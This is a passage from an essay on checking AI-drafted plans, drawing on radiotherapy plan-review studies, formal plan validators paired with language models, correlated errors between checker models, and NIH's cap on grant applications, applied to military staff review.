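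A medical physicist reviews the plan before the first session. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) recommends that the physicist confirm that the dose matches the prescription, that the planner used the right scan, and that the isocentre matches the marks on the patient's skin. The physicist also judges whether the dose pattern is reasonable and whether the machine could hit the patient. The oncologist is mainly responsible for judging whether the prescription suits the patient.

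### What hospital records show

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied three years of near misses at one institution. They found 356 potentially severe or critical errors that arose before the physics review. Physicists caught or could have caught 180 of these (51%) at the review. Of those 180, 125 went through the review, and physicists caught 47 (38%).

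The 38% could be too high or too low. The records leave out errors that nobody noticed, which makes the review look more effective than it was. They may also leave out small mistakes that a physicist fixed without reporting, which would make it look less effective.

### Seventeen planted errors

Gopan, Smith and colleagues avoided both problems in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (2018) by planting 17 errors in six mock patient charts. They chose errors that had been frequent and severe in incident reports. Eight physicists checked the charts as they would before a real treatment, with at least six checking each chart. The physicists caught 67% of the errors (uncertainty range 58% to 75%).

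The average hides large differences between types of error.

| Planted error | Reviews that caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the reference image for positioning the patient | 93% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | 92% |
| Invalid quality assurance test | 85% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning software | 38% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% |

A physicist can find a wrong dose by comparing two numbers. But if the planner used the wrong scan, the outlines, beams and doses can all agree and still be wrong for the patient. Judging by its margin of uncertainty, the 0% detection rate probably comes from only six reviews, so the true rate could be as high as 39%, which would still be poor for a serious error.

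The mock charts contained almost three errors each. Serious errors are much rarer in real plans, so the low-prevalence effect may push the catch rate below 67% in daily work. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2024) recommends practising on planted errors because a physicist may check several plans before meeting a significant problem.

### Checking plans that software drafted

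Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston are developing the Radiation Planning Assistant for clinics with few staff. It outlines organs and drafts treatment plans automatically. The researchers have tested whether people catch errors in its plans.

In *Development and validation of a checklist* (2022), Nealon, Court and colleagues gave eight physicists ten of these plans, five of which contained a planted error. The physicists caught 27 of 40 errors, or 68%. Two weeks later they reviewed ten new plans with a checklist based on an analysis of how the software and its users were likely to go wrong, and caught 35 of 40, or 88%. The largest reported gain was in catching doses that were too high or too low overall, which rose from 25% to 75%.

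Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used the checklist second. The physicists also complained that its 90 items repeated their normal checks. The researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 trainees, randomly assigned to work with or without it. Those with the checklist caught 70% of the errors, and those without it 53%. That difference could be due to chance. Several people had also dropped out of the checklist group, perhaps leaving the more diligent ones.

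The evidence for the checklist is therefore encouraging but not strong. Participants reported that it did not lengthen their reviews, most of which took less than half an hour. Reviewers use FEMA's checklist to confirm that a disaster plan covers each requirement, while they use this one to check the places where a particular tool tends to fail. They still need expertise. When the planned dose did not properly cover the area at risk, all the physicists with the checklist noticed, but only one in six of the trainees did.

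A clearer display can also help. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which four trainee oncologists compared prescriptions with the information entered into the software. They caught 75% of the planted errors and said the cramped list made mistakes easy to overlook. After the researchers rearranged the list, five new trainees caught every planted error. Each trainee had only two errors to find, so the samples are tiny, but the change required no extra reviewers.

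In the same tests, however, one radiation therapist, who positions patients and delivers the treatment, pointed out every error aloud but became distracted and approved all the scans anyway. In the final round, every physicist missed the gap left when the researchers deleted ten slices from the outline of a treatment area. The researchers decided not to count on the physicists' check to catch errors in the outlines and assigned that job to the oncologist's later review.

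### A wrong number at the start

Automation can also turn a person's mistake into a plan that looks sound. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether five physicists could catch such mistakes in a set of 20 prostate cancer plans. Oncologists add a margin around the area they want to treat, because patients and organs move. The standard margin was 6 millimetres, or 4 at the back, but in four plans the researchers entered 3 millimetres all round. The software then drafted plans that met their dose goals for the smaller area but gave too little dose to parts of the correct one.

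Two physicists never commented on margins and so missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Their catch rate alone therefore overstates how well they could tell wrong margins from correct ones.

Some reviewers raised false alarms because they measured the margins by hand, which is difficult in three dimensions. Others redrew the margins in a second program, which produced slightly different shapes from the first. An independent check needs an agreed tolerance, or reviewers will mistake harmless differences for errors. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the name of the treatment area did not help, perhaps because nobody expected a warning there.

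The physicists did better at catching wrong prescriptions. Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80%, but four of five caught the error in the first round and three of five in the second, which suggests about 70%. Nobody flagged a correct prescription. This check was much easier because the physicists had a written prescription to compare with the plan.

The researchers are now changing the software so that each hospital can set default margins, with an alert if a user changes one. This should prevent some errors before there is a plan to review.

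### Automatic checkers and heavy workloads

Software can take over many of the simple comparisons. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that checks more than 50 items in about ten seconds. Before the physicists' review, 48.6% of 463 plans contained at least one error. Of 159 other plans that physicists had already approved, 37.1% still had at least one.

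Most of these errors were minor, such as scheduling a type of image that the doctor had not ordered. Physicists may have let some of them pass on purpose, and the two batches contained different plans, so the figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate. But some mistakes in the instructions for moving the patient into position also got through. The program still leaves a person to check for use of the wrong scan, the error that every physicist missed in the planted-error study.

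The Mayo Clinic in Arizona has used a partly automated checker since 2020. Clouser, Chen and colleagues analysed 7,882 checks over four years in *Development of a hybrid automated chart checking, data collection, and analysis system* (2025). Software found 49% of the minor errors but only 36% of the major ones. Physicists found the rest and rejected 71 plans outright, or about one in 111.

Over the same period, the share of individual tests in which people found an error fell from 1.6% to 0.5%. Clouser and colleagues believe that planners were correcting more mistakes before the check, partly with new software. That is plausible, but the share would also have fallen if reviewers had started to rely on the automation and missed more errors. Planting errors at regular intervals would help to distinguish between these explanations.

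There is little direct evidence on how workload affects the catch rate. Clouser and colleagues list the effect of urgency as a question for future work. Indirect evidence comes from meetings in which oncologists review each other's plans. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* reports an average review time of about 2.7 minutes per patient. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which such meetings caught 55% of planted errors. The time spent on a plan and its place in the session seemed to affect the catch rate. Oncologists in these meetings check different things from physicists, so the gap between their 55% and the physicists' 67% does not measure the effect of haste.

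### How risk decides who checks what

No single check finds everything, so hospitals use several. AAPM's Task Group 275 set out how to choose them in *Strategies for effective physics plan and chart review in radiation therapy* (Ford, Conroy and colleagues, 2020). The group listed ways a treatment can go wrong and scored how often each happens, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk number. For example, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* scores an incomplete review by the doctor at 3 for frequency, 10 for harm and 10 for difficulty of detection, which gives 300. This was the fourth-highest risk in the whole process, even though the assessors thought incomplete reviews were uncommon.

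The task group identified 112 high-risk failures for the first review of ordinary external-beam treatments. A hospital can concentrate on these and check for the worst more than once. The companion guideline by Xia and colleagues divides the work roughly as follows.

| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Software | Whether numbers match and the required approvals exist |
| Planner, before handing over the plan | Right patient, scan, treatment site and dose |
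| Physicist, before treatment | Dose pattern, isocentre and other technical details |
| Therapist, before treatment | Prescription and isocentre again, consent and patient position |
| Physicist, during the first week | The plan again, to find any gross error the first review missed |

The checks overlap deliberately. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) reports that therapists at one hospital group caught many of the errors that physicists had missed. Staff at the same hospital group also meet daily to review prescriptions and outlines before anyone drafts a plan. These meetings caught between 50% and 91% of the common errors they were best placed to find, depending on the type. A later physics review caught only 7 of 22 poor plans. The results aren't directly comparable because the errors differ, but an early meeting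 also keeps the planner from building on a wrong outline.

In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues estimated how much such layers could achieve by examining incident reports from two clinics and identifying which checks could have found each error. The physicist's review could have found 63% of the serious errors, and seven checks together could have found 97%. These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts, because they assume that checkers notice every error their checks could reveal. The physicists in the 2016 study caught only 38% of the detectable errors that reached them.

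### Two checks in a row

The benefit of a second check depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose 1,000 plans each contain one error, and each check catches 67% of the errors, as in the planted-error study. The first check misses 330. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 33% of those 330, which leaves 109. Together the two checks catch 89%.

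Now suppose that half of the 330 errors each check misses are errors that neither can detect, perhaps because both rely on the same scan. Each check also misses 165 of the other 835 errors, or about 20%. If those misses are independent, the second check misses about 20% of the 165 that the first missed, or about 33 errors. In total, 165 + 33 = 198 errors get through, so the two checks together catch only about 80%.

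| Number of checks | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed if checks share half their blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| One | 330 | 330 |
| Two | 109 | 198 |
| Three | 36 | 171 |

When the blind spots overlap, a third check of the same kind finds only 27 more errors. One new check that could detect the 165 hidden errors, such as comparing the scan's date and identity with the original order, would catch far more.

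Shared blind spots can also make a clinic overestimate its catch rate. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) estimates the rate from the number of errors each of two successive checks finds. If the first finds 8 and the second finds 2 more, the estimated catch rate is 1 − 2/8, or 75%, and the two checks together would miss about 6%. The method is practical because it needs only ordinary records, but it assumes that both checks are equally good and that their misses are independent.

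In the example with shared blind spots, the first check finds 670 errors and the second finds 132 more. The formula gives a catch rate of 80% per check and suggests that about 4% of errors get past both, but 20% actually do. The 165 errors that neither check can detect never enter the records, so counting recorded errors can't reveal them. Planting errors of the same kind would reveal the problem, because the person who planted them knows the total.

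### What a planning staff could borrow

Plans are easier to check in radiotherapy than in staff planning. Most prostate patients in a clinic have similar plans, and the physicist can compare each draft with the doctor's written prescription. The rules change slowly enough for a checklist to stay useful. Therapists take images and physicists check the chart again in the first week, so they find many mistakes within days. Unlike staff planners, radiotherapy planners also don't face an enemy who tries to mislead them.

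Trained physicists still missed about a third of the planted errors under these conditions. A military staff might do better if its specialists each examined a different part of the plan. But one officer with 12 minutes to check an unfamiliar plan is unlikely to do as well as the physicists, and a headquarters shouldn't assume otherwise without measuring it.

The method carries over much better than the percentages. Gopan and colleagues took their errors from incident reports, so a headquarters would first have to record the mistakes its reviewers find in AI drafts. The errors the Fort Polk captains listed would be a start. The headquarters would also need to include errors that people found only after approval, or the test would contain only the kinds that reviewers already catch.

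A small test would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 13 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate would be 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. The physicists' study narrowed its range to 17 points with 113 chances to catch an error. A headquarters could collect that many chances over several exercises if it kept the AI tool and the review procedure much the same.

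Organizations can also use planted errors to decide who may approve plans. The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant intend to require new users to find every known error in a set of test plans before they can use the software. A headquarters could test officers the same way before they review AI-drafted orders, and test them again when the software changes. It would have to keep the test orders strictly separate from real ones so that no unit acts on a test order.

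## Software that checks plans

In radiotherapy, software can make many of the simple comparisons, but a person still has to notice a wrong scan. A headquarters could divide the work of checking a staff plan in a similar way. Researchers have built programs that test a plan as fast as a language model can draft it. How much these programs help depends on how many of the plan's errors break a written rule.

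### A supply plan, step by step

A validator is a program that tests a plan against explicit rules and reports where the plan breaks them. Suppose a relief team has to move 20 tonnes of water from a depot to a hospital across a river. It has two trucks, which each weigh 10 tonnes empty and can carry 12 tonnes. The only bridge can take one truck at a time, weighing up to 20 tonnes including its load.

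The validator begins with the state, which is a list of what is true. At first, the water and both empty trucks are at the depot, and the bridge is open. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. The goal is 20 tonnes of water at the hospital.

A language model drafts a plan that puts 12 tonnes on the first truck and 8 on the second. The total is right and neither truck exceeds its capacity, so a hurried reader might approve it. The validator passes both loading steps but reports an error at the first crossing, where the loaded truck's weight of 22 tonnes breaks a precondition. The model redrafts the plan with 10 tonnes on each truck.

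| Step | Preconditions tested | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load truck 1 | Truck and water at the depot, load within capacity | 10 tonnes at the depot, 10 on truck 1 |
| Load truck 2 | Truck and water at the depot, load within capacity | 10 tonnes on each truck |
| Drive truck 1 across | Bridge open and clear, weight within 20 tonnes | Truck 1 at the hospital |
| Drive truck 2 across | Bridge open and clear, weight within 20 tonnes | Both trucks at the hospital |
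| Unload truck 1 | Truck at the hospital | 10 tonnes at the hospital |
| Unload truck 2 | Truck at the hospital | 20 tonnes at the hospital, which is the goal |

Now suppose a flood swept the bridge away last night and nobody has updated the data. All six steps still pass, because the validator checks the plan only against the data. It also can't detect that the hospital has plenty of water and needs insulin instead, because the team gave it the wrong goal.

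Real validators work in much the same way. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that it can parse each action, that the preconditions hold and that the final state meets the goal. The best-known validator, VAL, reads plans in a standard formal language for planning problems. Howey, Long and Fox first developed it for an international competition between planning programs (*VAL*) and later used it in a tool for planning space operations (*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*).

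### What theory says about making and checking plans

Making a plan can require an enormous search. A problem with only 50 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a truck is at the depot, has up to 2^50 states, or about a quadrillion. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan can reach the goal is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* that this holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

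A validator checks a plan in a single pass, without any search, so the time it takes grows with the number of steps and the number of conditions at each step. A plan with 500 steps and ten conditions per step takes about 5,000 simple comparisons, which a laptop can finish in well under a second.

Planners often break a large task into smaller ones, as CADET did, which can make a plan harder to check. There may be several permitted ways to break the task down. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of someone who has to leave the house before walking anywhere, but can take either the stairs or the lift. To check such a plan, a program has to work out whether the listed actions could have come from one of the permitted breakdowns.

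Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that this check is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a suggested breakdown, but no known method always finds one quickly. The hard part is matching actions to tasks. If a plan has thirty identical truck trips and ten tasks that could each account for several of them, the program may have to try a vast number of combinations. The check becomes manageable if every permitted breakdown puts its subtasks in a fixed order. The drafting software could also avoid most of the matching by labelling each trip with the task it serves.

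These results support the claim that checking is easier than planning, but only for a program that tests a plan against a complete set of rules and facts. They describe the worst case, and planning programs solve many ordinary problems in seconds. They also cover only whether a plan works. To confirm that it is the fastest, a program would have to rule out every faster alternative, which requires the kind of search that planning does. Plans with branches, such as "if the bridge is out, use the ferry", can also be much harder to check, according to work by Lang and Zanuttini that Behnke and colleagues cite.

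Most importantly, the theory assumes the facts are already known, so it doesn't cover the time needed to find them. Finding out that the bridge had closed was the slow part of checking the county's evacuation plan.

### Pairing a language model with a validator

In early experiments, a language model produced many more valid plans when a validator judged its drafts than when it judged them itself. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 100 problems about moving blocks on a table into a required arrangement. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-4 produced 40 valid plans. It produced 55 when it judged its own plans and redrafted the ones it rejected, up to 15 times, and 88 when the validator VAL did the judging instead.

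GPT-4 approved 92 of its final plans, and 38 of those, about four in ten, were invalid. It rejected only 7 of the 45 invalid final plans, but this understates how often it caught bad ones, because most of the plans it rejected went back for redrafting and weren't counted.

A correct verdict mattered more than detailed criticism. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when VAL reported only whether a plan was valid, and 43 when VAL also identified the first error, a difference that could be due to chance. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave no feedback at all and repeated the original request until a reliable checker approved an answer. This kept most of the improvement. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, results got worse on almost all of their problems, partly because it rejected correct answers.

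The same research group proposed a general design called LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). A language model drafts a plan, and separate programs check it. Some of these programs test hard constraints, such as timing and resources. Others assess style or preference, and these can be language models themselves. The drafting model receives the feedback and tries again until the plan passes all the hard tests.

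With VAL as the critic, this method solved 82% of the block problems within 15 rounds and 70% of a set of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of the block problems when the researchers gave the blocks and actions misleading names, because the model rarely drafted anything close to a valid plan. When the method failed, the user got no plan, which is much safer than getting an approved plan that doesn't work.

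Kambhampati and colleagues kept people out of the cycle of drafting and redrafting because it would take too much of their time. Instead, experts help write and correct the rules once for each type of problem, and users clarify what they want from each plan. If experts spend ten hours on rules that then serve 1,000 plans, that is 36 seconds of their time per plan. But a mistake in the rules affects all 1,000 plans, so the rules need much more careful review than any single plan.

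### How newer models plan and judge plans

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best specialised planning program. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 had solved none. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

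Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, and a language model can't guarantee that its plans are valid, so the researchers checked every plan with VAL. Specialised planning programs also solved many of the tasks in seconds on a single processor, so a staff whose problem is already in formal language may not need a language model to draft the plan.

Models have also become better at checking their own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told a model to go through its plan one action at a time, testing the preconditions and working out the next state, much as a validator does. The score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on small block problems, but only from 18.9% to 32.8% on a harder set of delivery problems.

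*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a model to check a plan written in ordinary language. The model either judged the plan directly or translated it into a formal description for a separate program to test. The table shows catch rates calculated from the paper's published scores. The first two columns leave out plans on which the method gave no verdict.

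| Method | Invalid plans caught | Valid plans wrongly rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges directly | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-4o translates for a program | 60% | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-5 judges directly | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 translates for a program | 99% | 7% | 7% |

GPT-5 was nearly perfect when it judged plans directly, and adding a formal test made the results slightly worse. The testing program follows its rules exactly, but the model can make mistakes when it translates a plan for the program. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the test without fully matching what the plan was meant to do. A staff could avoid some of this risk by having the drafting software produce its schedules and load tables as structured data from the start.

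The plans in this test were simple, and good results on short plans may not carry over to long ones. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes small models trained to judge plans of up to 100 actions, then tested on plans of up to 200. They stayed accurate on some types of problem but became less accurate on others. A validator applies the same tests to every action, however long the plan is.

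Language models are more useful for checks that nobody has written as rules, such as looking for something the plan should have mentioned. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of written reasoning, found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to spot. A model caught 31% of omissions when given a general instruction and 79% when given a list of error types to look for, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both cases. An instruction aimed at omissions raised the share caught to 90%, but the model then also objected to half of the sound texts. A reviewer who wants a model to look for missing subjects should therefore specify what kinds to look for and expect false alarms.

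### Whether a second model catches the first one's errors

If one model drafts a plan, a second could check it within seconds. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from their own family. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks, so a second model may be better at finding a double-booked bus than a false statement about a bridge.

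Models from different families still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, as do models from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this matters when two models judge the same claims. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of the false claims, the share that both accept is

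p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical.

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 1% of them. Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, both models would accept 4.2% and 3.3% of the false claims, respectively. Halving each model's error rate to 5% would help more than using models from different families, since both would then accept only 2.0% even at the higher correlation.

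The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With a different type of classifier, mixing families raised this share slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

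These findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who found the clearest advantage when they compared a checker from another model family with a model checking its own answers. Gorbett and colleagues always used two separate models, so they did not make this comparison. Neither study tested plans or the strongest current models, so the percentages may not apply to a headquarters. The findings are still a reason to choose a second checker first by its measured catch rate and only then by its developer.

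### What software leaves for people

In the county's evacuation plan, a validator could find the double-booked buses, drivers on shift for too long and neighbourhoods with no shelter. With current data, it could also test whether the plan was feasible, as DART did for ships and ports. It could check that the nursing home's residents leave first, but only after someone had decided that they should and added that as a rule.

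Checking whether a plan's facts are true is harder to automate because the software needs a second source of information. A program could compare the route with the highway department's closure list, much as Central Command's new flags compare target records with other data. The program would catch a closure only if the department had already recorded it.

If a validator did half of the two-hour check in the earlier illustration, keeping up with 20 plans an hour would still take 20 reviewers. For the original four to keep up, the validator would have to do 90% of the check. That may be possible for routine plans that share the same roads, vehicles and assumptions, but it is unlikely for plans that each depend on different facts.

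Little public evidence shows how far military staffs have got with this. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that few evaluations of complete systems for generating courses of action are public. The experiments with blocks and deliveries used complete rules and correct facts, which a headquarters would have to supply itself.

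### Whether a passed check makes reviewers relax

A reviewer who knows that a plan has passed every rule could use the time saved to call the highway department, or could assume the plan is fine and approve it. Bara (2026) argues in *HAIF*, a proposal for organising teams that work with AI, that people scrutinise AI output less because it looks polished, but gives no measurements. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people check a plan less carefully after a validator has passed it.

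The closest evidence comes from Skitka's flight simulator study. When a computer aid failed to announce an event, students using the aid were far more likely to miss it than students without one. Like the aid's silence, a validator's clean report can lead people to think there is nothing to find. The Mayo Clinic's partly automated checks also found fewer errors over time, but better planning could explain that.

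Even if reviewers do become less careful, a validator can still be worth having. Suppose that 100 plans are flawed and that reviewers working alone catch 67 of them, the rate in the radiotherapy study of planted errors. If 60 of the flawed plans break a rule, the validator catches all 60, and the reviewers need to catch only 7 of the other 40, or about 18%, to match the original 67. If they catch more than 7, the total improves.

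The margin is much smaller if only 20 of the flawed plans break a rule. The reviewers then have to catch 47 of the other 80, or 59%, to match the old total. If they paid slightly less attention and their catch rate fell from 67% to below 59%, the validator's benefit would be lost. An organisation therefore needs to know what kinds of errors its drafts contain before it can judge whether a validator makes approval safer.

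A headquarters could measure how a passed software check affects reviewers by planting errors that no rule covers, such as a route over a closed bridge, and telling only half of the reviewers that the plans had passed. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 67% to 50%, it would need to give each group about 130 chances to catch an error.

The validator's report might also be more useful if it listed the facts the plan depends on. For the supply plan, it could state that both crossings require the bridge to be open and give the date when somebody last confirmed that it was. A report that only says "Plan valid" gives a reviewer nothing to follow up. The validator has already used the fact about the bridge to test the preconditions, so listing it takes almost no extra work. For a plan with 500 actions, the report could sort the facts by how many actions depend on each, so that reviewers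 could call about the most important ones first.

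## Caps on how many plans reviewers receive

Validators shorten each check, but an organisation can also limit how many plans reach reviewers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced such a limit in September 2025. A grant application is a research plan with timings, staff and costs, and NIH relies on a limited number of scientists to judge it.

### Six applications a year

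AI tools let some researchers submit more than 40 different applications in a single round, according to a notice from NIH (2025). NIH now accepts no more than six applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. New proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count toward the limit, but training and conference grants do not. NIH also does not consider applications substantially written by AI to be the applicant's original ideas.

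The cap is much easier to enforce than the rule on AI writing, because NIH only has to count applications. To enforce the AI rule, it has to work out who or what wrote the text, partly with detection software.

NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. That makes a cap of six less disruptive, but it also limits how much work the cap can save. Suppose that 987 of 1,000 applicants submit an average of 1.5 applications each and the other 13 submit ten each. The cap removes 52 of about 1,610 applications, or 3%. It prevents any one person from flooding the reviewers, but the total could still rise to 6,000 if AI later helped all 1,000 people submit six each.

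Critics worried that the cap would hurt researchers who depend on applying often. Minding the Campus' *NIH's New Rules Try to Curb Tech Abuses* (2025), an opinion piece with little sympathy for them, quotes a report in *Science* that the cap would hamper a "survival strategy" and "squash collaborations like bugs". The cap could discourage collaborations because an application led by three scientists uses one of the six places for each of them. But NIH doesn't limit how many applications can list someone as a co-investigator, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026). This protects some collaborations but also leaves a loophole. A researcher with 40 drafts could submit six and ask six colleagues with unused places to lead the other 34.

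### Record numbers under the cap

Applications reached a record despite the cap. NIH reviewed 33,640 for its May 2026 advisory council, apparently the first under the cap, based on the due dates in UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that by September the agency had more than 35,000 for the January 2027 council, with small-business applications still to come.

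To cope with its review workload, NIH now discusses 30% to 35% of applications at most review meetings, down from about half. About one application in six therefore misses a discussion it would previously have had. Three assigned reviewers still write a critique of every application, and applications in the middle third can still win funding without a discussion.

NIH first made these changes after a 43-day government shutdown, so it would be wrong to blame them on AI or on a failure of the cap. Jacobson (2026) reports in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* that more than 32,000 applications were waiting when staff returned, and that NIH ultimately cancelled more than 500 review meetings. In a November 2025 post that the University of Central Florida shared with its researchers (UCF, 2025), NIH said the changes would "not substantially degrade" review. It has since extended them because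 of the number of applications. There appear to be no public figures on how many applications the cap blocked or whether reviewers now judge better or worse.

Some of the reviewing load may also have moved to other funders. UC Davis advised its researchers to seek money from them as well. Health Research Alliance's *Meeting the Moment* (April 2026) described unprecedented growth in applications to non-profit funders, but linked it to researchers' needs and changes in federal funding, not to the cap.

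### Limiting the load without judging the content

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a general case for such limits in fields where mistakes can do severe harm, no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is correct, a person or organisation answers for the errors, and anyone may submit. Patent offices and scientific journals are examples. Naito argues that if submissions keep exceeding what reviewers can handle, review becomes nominal, and reviewers keep approving work without really scrutinising it.

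Naito takes that claim from his own earlier paper, but he also cites evidence from patent examiners. Some promotions leave examiners less time for each application. After these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. This is some of the best evidence that having less time per item makes real reviewers more lenient.

Naito also argues that hiring can't solve the problem for long. If capacity is s times the current load and stays fixed, while the load grows by a share g each year, reviewers become overloaded after

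ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years

If the number of plans grows 30% a year, a review office with twice the capacity it needs will reach its limit in 2.6 years. Doubling its staff adds only another 2.6 years, while slowing growth to 15% extends the original 2.6 years to 5.0. These figures assume that growth continues at a steady percentage. If the office can hire at the same rate, it won't run out of capacity.

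A limit needs a way to choose which submissions get in. Flow-by-Flow scores each one by features that a program can count, such as pages, claims and references. It divides each count by a typical past value, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. A patent application with twice the usual pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Without such a score, people limited to a few applications have a reason to make each one longer. Naito rules out judging quality at this stage because an AI judge would make its own errors and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to save.

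The institution then caps the hours its reviewers work, for example at 100 a week. Anyone who exceeds the score threshold or a personal allowance must give up some of their own time. In Naito's illustration, the applicant shows identification and waits two hours in an office, or 16 hours if the score is eight times the threshold. He doesn't recommend this as it stands, since it would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away. The example only shows that a rule can slow mass submission without anyone judging content and without letting rich applicants pay a fee instead.

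The only test is a simulation with assumed figures. In the median run, reviewers became overloaded in year five if the institution only added capacity, and in year eight with the full design. The advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to beat the score within about six years. The limit on submissions per person held up better than the score. But even with the full design, the institution could handle only half of the demand by year ten in the median run, so it would have to turn work away or let it wait.

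Laws on human oversight don't settle who should wait when plans arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Naito points out that such rules describe what reviewers must do, but not how review capacity should keep up with the volume of material to review.

### A headquarters that can check six plans a day

Naito excludes organisations that control their own caseload, and a headquarters partly controls its own. A commander who is short of reviewers can ask for fewer options, whereas NIH can't limit how many ideas scientists have. But the enemy and higher headquarters also create work, so the staff still needs a rule for busy days.

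Suppose a headquarters has 12 hours of reviewers' time a day and a proper check takes two hours, so it can check six plans a day. One morning its planning sections submit 20 AI-drafted plans. The staff could divide the six checks like this.

| Drafts | What the staff does | Checks used | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dangerous operations due tomorrow | Checks all of them | 3 | Reviewers miss an error anyway |
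| 8 routine supply runs | Checks two at random | 2 | A flawed run is among the other six |
| 5 plans for next week | Queues them | 0 | The facts change while they wait |
| 4 extra versions of the same operations | Refuses them | 0 | One of them was the best option |
| An emergency that may come up | Keeps a place free | 1 | Nobody uses the place |

Refusing plans is the only choice that removes work for good, but the staff has to refuse them without reading them closely. If it picked six of the 20 at random, the best plan would have a 30% chance of being reviewed. The sections know their drafts better, so the staff could let each section choose a fixed number to submit. It could also turn away any draft that doesn't name the person who confirmed its main facts. The limit should be in hours of review time, or a section will combine three plans into one long document.

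A queue works if the rush is short. If every day were like this one, the queue would grow by at least four plans a day, even with the staff using the free place to reduce it. After five days it would hold at least 20 plans, more than three days' work, and some of the information in them would be out of date. The staff should also take plans in order of deadline and possible harm. Otherwise the section that drafts fastest gets most of the reviewers' time.

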